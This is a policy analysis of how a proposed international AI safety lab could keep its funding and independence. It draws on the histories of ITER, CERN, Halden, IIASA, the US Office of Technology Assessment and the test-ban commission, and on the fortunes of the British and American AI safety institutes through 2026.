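Spain lost to France in the contest to be Europe's candidate to host ITER, but Barcelona got the headquarters of the agency that manages Europe's contribution.

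ITER's partners originally planned for Europe to pay half the bill and five others to pay a tenth each. When India joined, they changed the shares to 5/11 (45.5 percent) for Europe and 1/11 (9.1 percent) for each of the other six members.

Europe's share is so large partly because it is the host, but France does not pay it alone. The European Union's budget covers about four fifths, and France the remaining fifth. France's direct payment is therefore about 1/11 of the total:

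1/5 × 5/11 = 1/11

France's share is the same as that of Japan or the United States. France also pays through its contributions to the EU budget, and local authorities around Cadarache promised another €467 million. But dozens of governments share the host's bill, which made it easier for France to win the contest to host ITER and for Europe to keep paying afterwards.

### Congress stops paying

The agreement to build ITER took effect in October 2007. Two months later, Congress budgeted $10.7 million for the American part of the project for 2008, although President Bush had asked for $160 million. Congress had been arguing with the White House about total spending, and ITER was one of several science programmes that lost money at the last minute.

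The United States remained a member of ITER and still owed its full share. Most of that share was equipment from American companies, so the cut mainly delayed orders to them. Congress provided $124 million for 2009, and the United States did not have to renegotiate its membership.

A more serious threat came in the mid-2010s, as ITER fell further behind schedule. Congress's auditors found in 2014 that the estimated American cost had grown by almost $3 billion since 2006. Senate appropriators repeatedly proposed to stop paying, while the House wanted to continue. In 2016 the Energy Department recommended that the United States stay in for the time being and press for better management. The American contribution for 2017 was only $50 million. It recovered to $242 million a year in the early 2020s, and Congress provided $240 million for 2024. President Trump's January 2026 list of 66 international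 bodies to leave did not include ITER.

American support for ITER has survived four changes of president since 2003, but the largest yearly payment was more than twenty times the smallest. A reactor project can wait for a late magnet, though the delay is very expensive. An AI lab that received only 7 percent of an important member's contribution, as ITER did in 2008, would have to cancel tests and might lose the people who ran them.

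### What a host gains and what others can charge for it

Hosts have been the most loyal members of both organisations. Since France was chosen to host ITER, it has had presidents and governments of the left and right, and none of them has tried to leave ITER or CERN. This is probably because hosting brings jobs, prestige and money from other countries every year, much of which goes to local builders, suppliers and landlords.

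Other members know this and use it to make the host pay more. Germany and Britain did so in 1994. In slides from 2024, Lilienthal asked for "appropriate participation of host countries" in the FCC, especially in its construction works, and listed "Host Countries??" among the open questions about who will pay.

A rough calculation shows how much extra an AI lab's members could ask the host country to pay. Suppose the lab spends half of its €200 million budget in the host country, and the host pays 15 percent of the total. About €85 million of the local spending then comes from abroad. The host's workers and offices would have other uses without the lab, so suppose each foreign euro is worth 25 cents to the host. Hosting is then worth about €21 million a year, so the host could just accept paying an extra 10 percent of the budget, or €20 million. ITER's formula would raise the host's bill from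 €30 million to €91 million, which would make sense only if the host greatly valued the prestige or the research, or could share the bill as France did.

Members have more bargaining power over the host's share before they choose a site. ITER's partners negotiated before construction, when two potential hosts were competing for the reactor, and could use one host's offer to seek a better one from the other. CERN's members were negotiating over a tunnel that already existed, and they got about two thirds of what they asked for. An AI lab's founders should therefore settle the host's share first. They should also set a deadline, because eighteen months of argument would set back an AI lab far more than it set back a reactor.

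The United States cancelled the Super Collider despite being its host, but the project had attracted almost no foreign money, so American taxpayers paid for nearly everything spent in Texas. SuperB had a similar problem in Italy. Hosting seems to create loyalty when it brings in foreign money, and a host that pays for nearly everything has much less reason to continue.

An AI lab would probably give its host country less reason to support it than CERN or ITER does, because it would be easier to move. CERN's 27-kilometre tunnel can't be moved, but a few hundred researchers could be working in another city within months. The host would therefore lose less if the lab closed. It would also have to worry that the other members might move the lab elsewhere, a threat CERN's members never had.

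### The cost of lasting

When members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to cost about €5 billion to build and to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016. In 2010 the date moved to 2019, and in 2016 it moved to 2025. Under ITER's 2024 schedule, research would begin in 2034, and the reactor would start using the fuel mixture needed for large amounts of fusion power in 2039. The new plan added €5 billion to a cost that was already about four times the original estimate.

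Some of the delay comes from the way ITER keeps its members. Each government wanted its own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so the members supply most of the machine as parts rather than cash. Europe and South Korea made sections of the same steel vessel, and Europe and Japan made the large magnets around it. In 2022 engineers found that the edges of some vessel sections did not match closely enough to weld, and the repairs took years. This arrangement raises R, the return that gives each member a reason to stay, but it leaves the central managers with little power over the suppliers.

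Promising Japan the top job as compensation for losing the bid to host ITER may have added to the problem. The first two directors-general were Japanese, and an outside assessment in 2013 strongly criticised the project's management and slow decisions. It would be unfair to blame their nationality or the two individuals, but reserving the post for one country narrows the choice of candidates. An AI lab's founders would do better to compensate a losing bidder with a second site.

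ITER would have been difficult under any arrangement, because nobody had built such a machine before. CERN received most of the money for its collider in cash, one management team ran the project, and the collider started about three years late. The comparison is partial, because CERN had decades of experience with accelerators, while ITER had to create an organisation and a reactor at the same time.

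Riordan suggested to Llewellyn Smith that CERN's Council protects its managers from politics in a way that ITER's arrangements do not. Llewellyn Smith, who had also chaired ITER's council, agreed that this was true in CERN's early years, when Council members championed the laboratory to their own governments. He thought this had since changed, and Germany's 1996 demand suggests he was right.

ITER's members tolerate its delays partly because a working fusion reactor would still be valuable in 2039. Tests of AI models go out of date much faster, so a safety lab that opened even three years late might miss the systems its founders were worried about. An AI lab could copy the features that keep ITER's members together, such as national contracts, high exit costs and unanimous decisions, and become just as hard to shut down. But if it also became as slow as ITER, it would stop being useful long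 before any member left.

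## Safety and advisory bodies that had no great machine to protect them

ITER's members can expect a reactor, but an AI safety lab would produce little besides findings. Four bodies with similar output are closer comparisons: a nuclear safety project in Norway, a research institute near Vienna, an advisory office of the US Congress, and a commission that monitors for nuclear tests. Three of them still operate after serious funding problems, but Congress closed its advisory office in 1995.

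### Halden's three-year rounds

In 1958 seven countries agreed to share the cost of nuclear safety research at Halden, a town in southern Norway with a research reactor inside a mountain. Researchers tested how nuclear fuel behaves when it overheats or stays in use for a long time. Later they also studied how control-room operators cope with stress and confusing displays. A Norwegian foundation, the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), ran the project under what is now the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

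Halden's members committed money for only three years at a time, and by 2018 they had renewed the agreement about twenty times. A lab would need nearly a 97 percent chance of renewal each time to have even odds of twenty renewals in a row, so renewal at Halden must have been close to routine.

*NRC Plans to Participate in the OECD Halden Reactor Project During 2000-2002* (Travers, 1999), a memo to the heads of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, suggests why. It calculated that $2.85 million would buy the results of a $40 million programme. The commission used them to check the safety of new kinds of fuel and to write its guidance on control rooms. Congress had to appropriate the money, as with American payments to the space station.

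Most members were regulators, research institutes and companies. In 1999 the project had 14 full members, which could vote on the programme and budget, and 11 associates, which could attend meetings but not vote. As the host country, Norway paid about 35 percent of the joint programme's costs according to IFE's *The Halden Reactor Project*, or about 30 percent according to World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned*.

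The Halden project sent its reports and data to members, so an organisation that stopped paying risked losing research it used in its daily work. This made B, the benefit a member gives up by leaving, much larger than it would be for a lab that publishes everything. Halden still shared some of its work publicly. Between 2021 and 2023 its control-room researchers issued 72 reports and presented 57 conference papers, a mix close to the compromise suggested earlier for an AI lab.

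Members could also commission private tests and decide whether to share the results. IFE later reported that staff had altered data or test set-ups in some of these projects and hidden the changes. The investigation found no irregularities in the joint programme. An AI lab might be tempted to sell private tests to companies when money is short, but a similar scandal could make governments doubt all its results.

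### A host institute closes the reactor

IFE's board, not the members, closed the Halden reactor in June 2018, against the votes of the employees' representatives. IFE (2018) said it had lost more than €18 million on its nuclear work in seven years, mainly because of the market for the reactor's services. The reactor was already out of action after a safety valve failed, and its licence was due to expire in 2020.

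IFE tried to work out a new way of charging members. But it concluded that the reactor needed far more money and larger guarantees than a foundation could provide, according to World Nuclear News' *Norway considers future of Halden research reactor*. Bellona (2018), an environmental group that welcomed the closure, reported that the reactor was attracting fewer paying customers and would need another $18 million in revenue the next year to stay solvent.

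The past losses were about €2.6 million a year, which the Norwegian state could easily have covered. It provided emergency money in 2018, but IFE, the host institute, could not rely on getting more. IFE decided to stop carrying the financial risk of a facility that many countries used. Neither an election nor a budget crisis seems to have caused the closure.

The Super Collider's history suggested starting an AI lab inside an existing institute, but the institute's board might close the lab if the institute got into financial trouble, even if every member wanted to continue. Members should agree in advance who covers losses, and they should own the lab's essential equipment and data or have the right to take them over.

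After the closure, the project's two kinds of research had very different prospects. The fuel researchers moved their remaining experiments to Studsvik in Sweden and preserved the reactor's results in a database. Their project ends in December 2026, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Reactor Project*. The control-room researchers needed a simulator and trained operators, but no reactor. They started a separate project in 2021, and the Norwegian government promised 21 million kroner a year for the first three years.

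The control-room project has a budget of €14.58 million for 2024 to 2026, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*. With about €3.9 million for the fuel research, the total is roughly half of what members spent in 2000 to 2002, without adjusting for inflation. Halden has survived as a much smaller operation, and the research that depended on its expensive reactor is ending first.

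IFE's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Halden HTO Project* (2026) lists 20 remaining parties from 11 countries as of June 2026, including the US Department of Energy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a nuclear engineering institute in Shanghai. The two US agencies were still members five months after President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 other bodies. A project run by technical agencies may be too obscure to attract a president's attention, although the order did cover the study group on lead and zinc, which is also obscure.

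### An academy keeps America's seat

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) did attract a president's attention. East and West created it near Vienna in 1972 so their scientists could work together on non-military problems such as energy, the environment and health. Its members are academies and other scientific organisations, but governments supply most of the money.

The United States originally paid $2.3 million a year, the same as the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration cancelled this funding early in its first term and took the US National Academy of Sciences out of the institute. Some five years later, Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, wrote that Reagan had also persuaded Margaret Thatcher to end British participation.

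Saving money does not explain the decision well, because $2.3 million was a trivial sum for the American government. Washington also continued to treat the institute as a security matter. The U.S. State Department's *NSC Review of NSF Grant* (1986) shows that the White House wanted the National Security Council to review any National Science Foundation proposal to fund the institute. A lab that included Chinese scientists would probably face similar suspicion.

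The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society of scholars, took over the American membership and raised private money for about a decade. Some government money also returned indirectly, through National Science Foundation grants to the academy for particular projects at the institute, including work on population ageing and the effects of climate. In April 1990, the State Department confirmed that one such grant was consistent with American foreign policy.

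In December 1989, as the Cold War was ending, President George H. W. Bush determined that the institute did useful work and deserved American support. The government resumed full funding in 1992, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*. By then, it had not funded the institute normally for about nine years.

Bush's decision also called for the institute to direct its research towards American concerns, especially global environmental change, according to a National Science Foundation grant record. An American committee then helped develop a ten-year plan, which the institute's council adopted in June 1991. This was a mild change of direction, since the institute had worked on the environment from the start. But an AI lab that had spent nine years short of money might accept less welcome conditions from a returning member.

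The National Academies took back the American membership in 2003, and the National Academy of Sciences is now the member. Its responsibilities include serving on the institute's council, according to the National Academies' *U.S. Committee for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)*.

Membership through academies did not by itself protect the institute from politics, because the Reagan administration was able to remove the first academy. The United States kept its seat because a second academy was willing to take it and could find the money, and the institute survived because enough of the other members kept paying.

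Founders of an AI lab could plan for this by letting a country's academy or a group of its universities take over the seat if the government leaves. Researchers in that country would keep their contacts, and a later government could return without renegotiating its membership. The substitute would probably need a reduced fee, because raising €30 million a year from donors is far harder than raising $2.3 million. AI companies could afford the full fee, but they would then be buying a seat in a lab that tests their models. An academy also could not overrule a government that blocked the lab's access to those models.

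### Congress closes its own adviser

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was funded only by Congress, which created it in 1972 to advise both parties on technical questions. Its governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In 1995, according to AIP, OTA had a budget of just under $22 million and 190 employees, and it produced around 50 publications a year.

Republicans had won control of both houses in November 1994 and promised to shrink Congress's own staff. Their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion, and closing the Office of Technology Assessment would provide about 11 percent of that cut. Senator Connie Mack, who helped lead the effort to close it, argued that other bodies, such as Congress's auditors, its research service or the National Academy of Sciences, could do its work. Vic Fazio, a Democratic congressman who defended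 the office, later told The Washington Spectator that Republicans had seen it as "a symbolically important entity to get rid of".

Congress could have afforded to keep the office. AIP reported that the House spending bill was $26 million below its limit, which was more than the office's whole budget. The decision not to keep it was therefore mainly political, although the new majority did want to spend less in general.

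The office came fairly close to surviving. Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, proposed cutting its budget to $15 million and moving its work into the Library of Congress. Sternberg's *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress* reports that the House narrowly approved this compromise, which surprised the office's director. On 20 July the Senate voted 54 to 45 to set aside a separate rescue attempt, which would have remained under consideration if five senators had changed sides. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that negotiators from the two houses then agreed to end the office. It closed on 29 September.

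The office's bipartisan design was not enough to save it. John Gibbons, who had run it for 14 years, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one" (*Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*). Many members of Congress could use its reports, but they had other sources of advice and did not need the office for a specific job in the way a nuclear regulator needs fuel data. The truce in de Figueiredo's model also requires each party to value something the other could destroy in retaliation, and equal seats on a board do not create that.

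Congress never repealed the law that created the office, notes the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The office is an extreme case of a zombie organisation, because it still exists in law but has no money or staff. In principle, its legal status makes it easier to revive, because supporters need only an appropriation. But the House rejected an attempt to do so in 2018, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million, Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reports. That would have been little more than a quarter of the 1995 budget, before adjusting for inflation.

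Supporters of an AI lab might therefore protect it better by giving several government departments a practical need for its results than by relying on a law that is hard to repeal. For example, if a regulator had to use the lab's test methods when approving AI systems for hospitals, closing the lab would create a problem for that regulator.

### A temporary commission that has lasted since 1996

Unlike the advisory office, which has a law but no money, the test ban commission is funded even though its treaty is not in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions and takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. By September 2025, 35 had done so, not including the United States, China or Russia.

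The states that signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set up a preparatory commission (CTBTO) in November 1996 to build the system for detecting violations. The system's stations pick up vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and traces of radioactive material. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of the 321 stations the treaty calls for, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It had 325 staff and a budget of $139.3 million, making it the closest of the four bodies in size to the imagined AI lab. Its budgets since 1997 total about $3.1 billion.

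Members get something for their money before the treaty takes effect. The commission sends them station data and its own analysis, and trains their experts to use both. The network also helps countries detect earthquakes and warn of tsunamis. At a 2025 conference, Germany called the network "the smoke detector" that keeps the world safe, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.

The stations and laboratories are also spread across 89 countries, so no single host could shut down the whole system. Hosting gives many governments a direct connection to the work, though it isn't always profitable. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains that host states are responsible for running the auxiliary seismic stations and must pay for them or find donors. Political support for a test ban must also matter. The evidence does not separate these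 motives, and diplomats' conference statements are a weak guide to why finance ministries pay.

The United States has been an unreliable payer before. In May 2007 it lost its vote after running up $38 million in arrears since 2002, when it was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget. The Washington Times (2007) reported that officials feared other countries would copy it and that they could not finish the network. But the commission kept building, and by 2024 it was collecting about 95 percent of its dues, so the United States must have paid at least part of its share.

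Collection then fell to about 84 percent in 2025, leaving roughly $22 million unpaid at year's end. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists Russia and Britain, but not the United States, among the 104 states that had paid in full. The American share is probably about 22 percent, or $31 million, so the United States could account for the entire shortfall even if it had paid part of its bill. As of 21 June 2026, the United States had not paid that year's dues in full and China had paid only part, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026).

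The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, complains that the United States pays to run its own monitoring stations and also subsidises other countries' stations through the commission. It wants the commission to cover most of the cost of the American stations. A government that runs a large national AI institute could make the same complaint about a joint lab. Founders could reduce the problem by counting some approved national work towards a member's contribution, but they would have to stop governments from passing off work they already did as a contribution.

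Members responded to the squeeze by keeping the 2026 budget at its 2025 cash level. They also let the commission keep $12.4 million of a $26.1 million surplus from earlier years, mostly to maintain the stations. The commission has already postponed replacing some major equipment, and its annual report warns that it cannot run ageing equipment indefinitely. An AI lab would need to replace its equipment much sooner.

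A treaty in force would not necessarily have brought in the missing money. In November 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose treaty is in force, was short of a quarter of its budget, largely because of American arrears (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

A preparatory commission, like ITER's provisional start, would let an AI lab begin work before ratification. The work could continue even if ratification stalled, as it has at the test ban treaty's preparatory commission in Vienna. But the Vienna commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. An AI lab in the same position could spend years developing test methods without any treaty right to examine companies' models.

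### What seems to have made the difference

| | Halden | IIASA | OTA | Test ban commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who valued the output | Regulators and nuclear companies | Scientists and some governments | Congressional committees, but not the new leaders | Governments and disaster-warning services |
| Physical asset | A reactor until 2018, now a simulator | No major machine | No major machine | About 300 stations around the world |
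| Who could end it alone | The host institute could close the reactor | No member did so by leaving | Congress | No single member has done so |
| Who held membership | Mostly regulators, institutes and companies | Academies and other scientific bodies | It had no outside members | Governments |

The clearest difference between IIASA and the advisory office is the number of funders. New American leaders stopped funding both for largely political reasons. IIASA's other members kept it open until the US government changed its mind, while the office closed within a year of the election. This also fits the statistics on national agencies and international organisations.

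A physical asset did not reliably protect these bodies. IIASA survived without one, and Halden's reactor became a financial burden, though the commission's network does give many states a stake. For an AI lab, who owns the computers and what they cost to run may matter more than how impressive they are.

Producing work that members needed probably helped Halden and the commission, but four chosen cases can only suggest causes. Unlike the other bodies, the advisory office had one payer, served one country and faced hostile leaders all at once, so its closure cannot show which of these mattered most. The cases are also well known partly because they lasted unusually long or ended dramatically. Small joint projects that members quietly stopped renewing after six years are harder to find, and they might have looked much like Halden at the same age.

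Technical agencies and academies can keep working together when their governments are on bad terms, but they usually have small budgets and limited authority. An AI lab costing €200 million a year would need governments as members to pay for it and to help it get access to models. Each government could name a technical body to do the daily work and keep the seat for a few years if the government stopped paying. An academy or university would be a safer choice for this role than the national AI institute, which the same government could close or redirect.

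## What happened to national AI safety institutes when governments changed

Britain and the United States each founded a national AI institute in November 2023, and the governing party has since changed in both countries. Neither new government closed its institute, but each changed the institute's name and purpose. By late 2026 the British institute had a growing budget and was still publishing test results, while the American one had no permanent director and had stopped publishing.

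### Britain's institute under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, announced the AI Safety Institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), where he said there was a global responsibility to understand and address AI's risks. The institute grew out of a taskforce his government had launched that spring with £100 million.

The institute has no founding law. It is a directorate of a ministry (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), so ministers can change its name, research programme or director without a vote in Parliament. MPs and peers have asked whether the government would give it legal powers. In March 2025 a junior minister replied that the government still hoped to legislate on the most powerful systems (Clark 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). By July the minister sounded less committed to legislation, answering that existing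 regulators were best placed to oversee most AI (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The House of Lords got much the same answer in October (Lloyd 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

Labour won the 2024 election and kept the UK's AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and said its researchers would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI.

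The change was narrower than the new name suggests. The institute lost some subjects but kept loss of control, the one that worried its founders most. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in a letter explaining the change that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The government also told the UK Parliament that the institute would test models from any country and share its research with allies.

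Its funding continued too. The government's 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If that covers four years, it comes to £60 million a year, or about $80 million. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, which fits this estimate. The joint lab imagined here, at €200 million a year, would have roughly three times the British institute's budget.

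In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not say over how many years. The money is presumably part of the £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence that the Prime Minister's Office mentioned in November. The institute had more than a hundred technical experts by then, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

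Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, also from Labour, as UK prime minister in July 2026. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) describes three years of investment in AI expertise under Conservative and Labour governments, and mentions a newly enlarged ministry for business, innovation, science and trade. Burnham seems to have moved the UK institute's parent department into this ministry, although the institute's website still gave the old department's name in December. The institute's researchers kept working through the reorganisation, and Burnham gave the minister for AI a seat at the cabinet table.

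Burnham's government has also given the institute the more diplomatic task of drafting technical standards for the G20. Under three prime ministers, its emphasis has moved from safety to security and then partly to standards. None of these changes needed a new law, and each left most of the earlier work in place.

### A warning the prime minister wanted to publish

The institute's directors can still speak publicly about the risk of loss of control, as De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In a passage that Byrne reprints, they wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

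The letter shows that the institute was still interested in its original subject after "security" was added to its name. It is weaker evidence of independence, because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office, and the letter supported the G20 plans he announced the same day. A letter in which the institute told a prime minister that the government's policy was dangerous would be better evidence.

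The institute has also worked closely with Downing Street. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This probably helped the institute's findings reach people who could act on them, but someone with both jobs may find it awkward to contradict the prime minister in public.

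Parliament has had less access. A committee of MPs asked to meet the institute in July 2026, for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and waited almost two months for confirmation. The institute then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. The committee's chair complained in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. The delay may have been an oversight, but no law protects the institute, and MPs who know its work would be useful allies if a minister tried to close it.

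### The American institute's three names

President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and immediately revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The institute's first director left in February. NIST dismissed some of its newer employees in early 2025, though it is unclear how many worked at the institute.

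In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a way to free companies from unnecessary rules. By November 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which also leaves out "safety".

Testing continued under the new names. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, cites two sources who said the centre was evaluating and researching frontier models much as it had under Biden. The centre still employed some of the government's strongest technical staff, but it lacked control over its leadership and its findings.

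In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation.

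In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. In the executive order, the administration asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to new models before release. Some officials complained that the order assigned another group work the centre was already doing.

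A pause in publishing like this one can last a long time without anyone deciding to make it permanent. Members of Congress asked about it in August, but the centre was still not publishing in November, and no law required it to.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Four months later, the head of NIST was still acting as director.

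Most recently, a White House office asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to two anonymous former officials who spoke to the Associated Press (via ABC News). The White House did not answer specific questions about the claim. Some critics fear that political staff could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since a president is more likely to fund an agency he controls.

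The centre already had little influence over important decisions. In summer 2026 the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Neither the government nor the companies have to follow the centre's advice.

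### What Congress has tried to do

Supporters in Congress want to write the centre into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would define its duties and authorise up to $20 million a year for it. Members of the House science committee wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and let the centre license private auditors of AI models. Most Democrats objected to its plan to override state AI laws, and its sponsors had not formally introduced it by July.

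Neither bill seems to have changed the centre's position by November, when it still received $10 million a year. A $10 million government loan spread over two years brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million. If Congress passed the larger bill, it would still have to appropriate the money each year.

A law might also protect the centre by naming its duties, because a president could not then simply give them to another office. But a general duty to "evaluate models" would not have prevented the order of June 2026, because the centre went on evaluating them. To prevent such an order, Congress would have to require publication, with an exception for dangerous details, and say who decides what counts as dangerous.

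Some legislators have also discussed moving the centre. The Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that a successful product is unsafe. The science committee's bill would order a study of whether to take the centre out of NIST. Other possible locations include the departments responsible for energy, defence and diplomacy, though a defence ministry would probably be even less willing to publish findings. Each member government of a joint AI lab would face a similar choice about which ministry should represent it.

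### A network that changed its name and its leader

The British and American institutes also belong to an international network, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The United States was the first chair.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The United States remained a member, and a month later Trump did not include the network in his list of 66 international bodies to leave.

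The members' main joint output has been a series of testing exercises. The first, in 2024, compared how different institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that anyone could download. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These exercises help show whether a score from one country means the same in another. Progress depends on how much time each institute can spare, because the network has no large shared budget or research staff.

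The change of leadership shows one advantage of having several members, since another country could take over coordination when the American government lost interest in the word "safety". But the new title shows that one government can influence the language of the whole group without leaving it. The members chose to drop "safety", which probably made it easier for Washington to stay.

Britain has organised a separate and more visible joint project, the International AI Safety Report. Its institute brought together more than a hundred experts to write the report, with advice from a panel nominated by over thirty governments. The project can survive a change of government in most of those countries, but it would be harder to continue if Britain stopped supporting it.

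### A model that British researchers could not test

Both institutes test models that private companies share voluntarily. For the British institute, this has worked very well at times. When Anthropic first limited access to Mythos in 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, the institute was the only body outside the United States to get it early, according to Cavanaugh and Singer. British ministers then used the institute's test results in the government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* to warn companies about faster and more capable attacks.

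In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. Jones reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed British testers. The model went only to American organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access. But OpenAI let the institute test its GPT-6 Astra model before release that same week.

Later that month it became clear that the White House had asked both companies to hold back new models. Stan reports, citing Politico, that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official described it as the administration's policy for every new frontier model. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, was also one of the officials who had told the American centre to stop publishing in June. His office had therefore helped to restrict both institutes within four months, although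 it had no authority over the British one.

The restriction caused alarm in Britain. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears that only Washington would get to review frontier models. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) calls the earlier arrangement a system of patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials now suspected, the US government.

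Britain got its access back within weeks. After British lobbying and talks with the US government, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that the institute would again test models before release. He was "very confident" about the latest models but warned that a country relying on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

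Evidence from December supports part of this. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives results for OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and testing them this way presumably required the company's help. The paper doesn't show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its most restricted models on the same terms.

More money would not have solved the problem in September. The institute already had a far larger budget than its American counterpart, and the £120 million increase came after the two governments had settled the dispute.

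Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are a partial substitute for access to closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that lost all access could therefore still study comparable abilities, but its warnings would come about half a year after the closed models' release, and it could not test those models' own safeguards.

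Dependence may also affect what researchers are willing to publish. A company that dislikes a report can be slower to share its next model, so researchers have a reason to be tactful even if nobody asks. There is no clear evidence that this has happened in Britain. In the documents they publish with new models, OpenAI and Anthropic have both listed several weaknesses that the British institute found, and Transformer notes that the same documents listed none from the American centre. The companies may simply find the British testing useful, and the American centre may have reported its findings privately.

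Cavanaugh and Singer suggest that Britain should offer something in return for access, such as the work of its specialised chip and scientific AI companies. The members of a joint lab might have more to bargain with. The Netherlands, for example, has the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. But it is unclear whether a government would risk a trade dispute with Washington over a safety lab.

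### Why the two institutes fared differently

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own founding law | No | No |
| Change of party since 2023 | Conservative to Labour, 2024 | Democratic to Republican, 2025 |
| Yearly public funding before any new increase | About £60 million ($80 million) | $10 million, or $15 million with a loan |
| Had a permanent head in November 2026 | Yes | No |
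| Publishes its test results | Yes | Not since June 2026 |

Neither institute has a law of its own. This helps explain why both governments could change their institutes so easily, but it does not explain the difference between the two. The protection Moe describes in the American system only helps an agency that Congress has put into law, so the president could change the American institute through the Commerce Department.

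The British institute's larger budget and staff probably helped it. Transformer estimates that it had more than three times as many employees as the American centre in mid-2026, and a larger team can produce more work that ministers and companies come to rely on. However, the money may be a result of political support rather than a cause of it, which is the same selection problem that affects the statistics on international organisations.

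Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in 2024, under Biden, and it was still getting $10 million in 2026. Apart from inflation, its funding was almost unchanged after the other party took power. The most important change was the loss of its freedom to publish, which its budget doesn't show.

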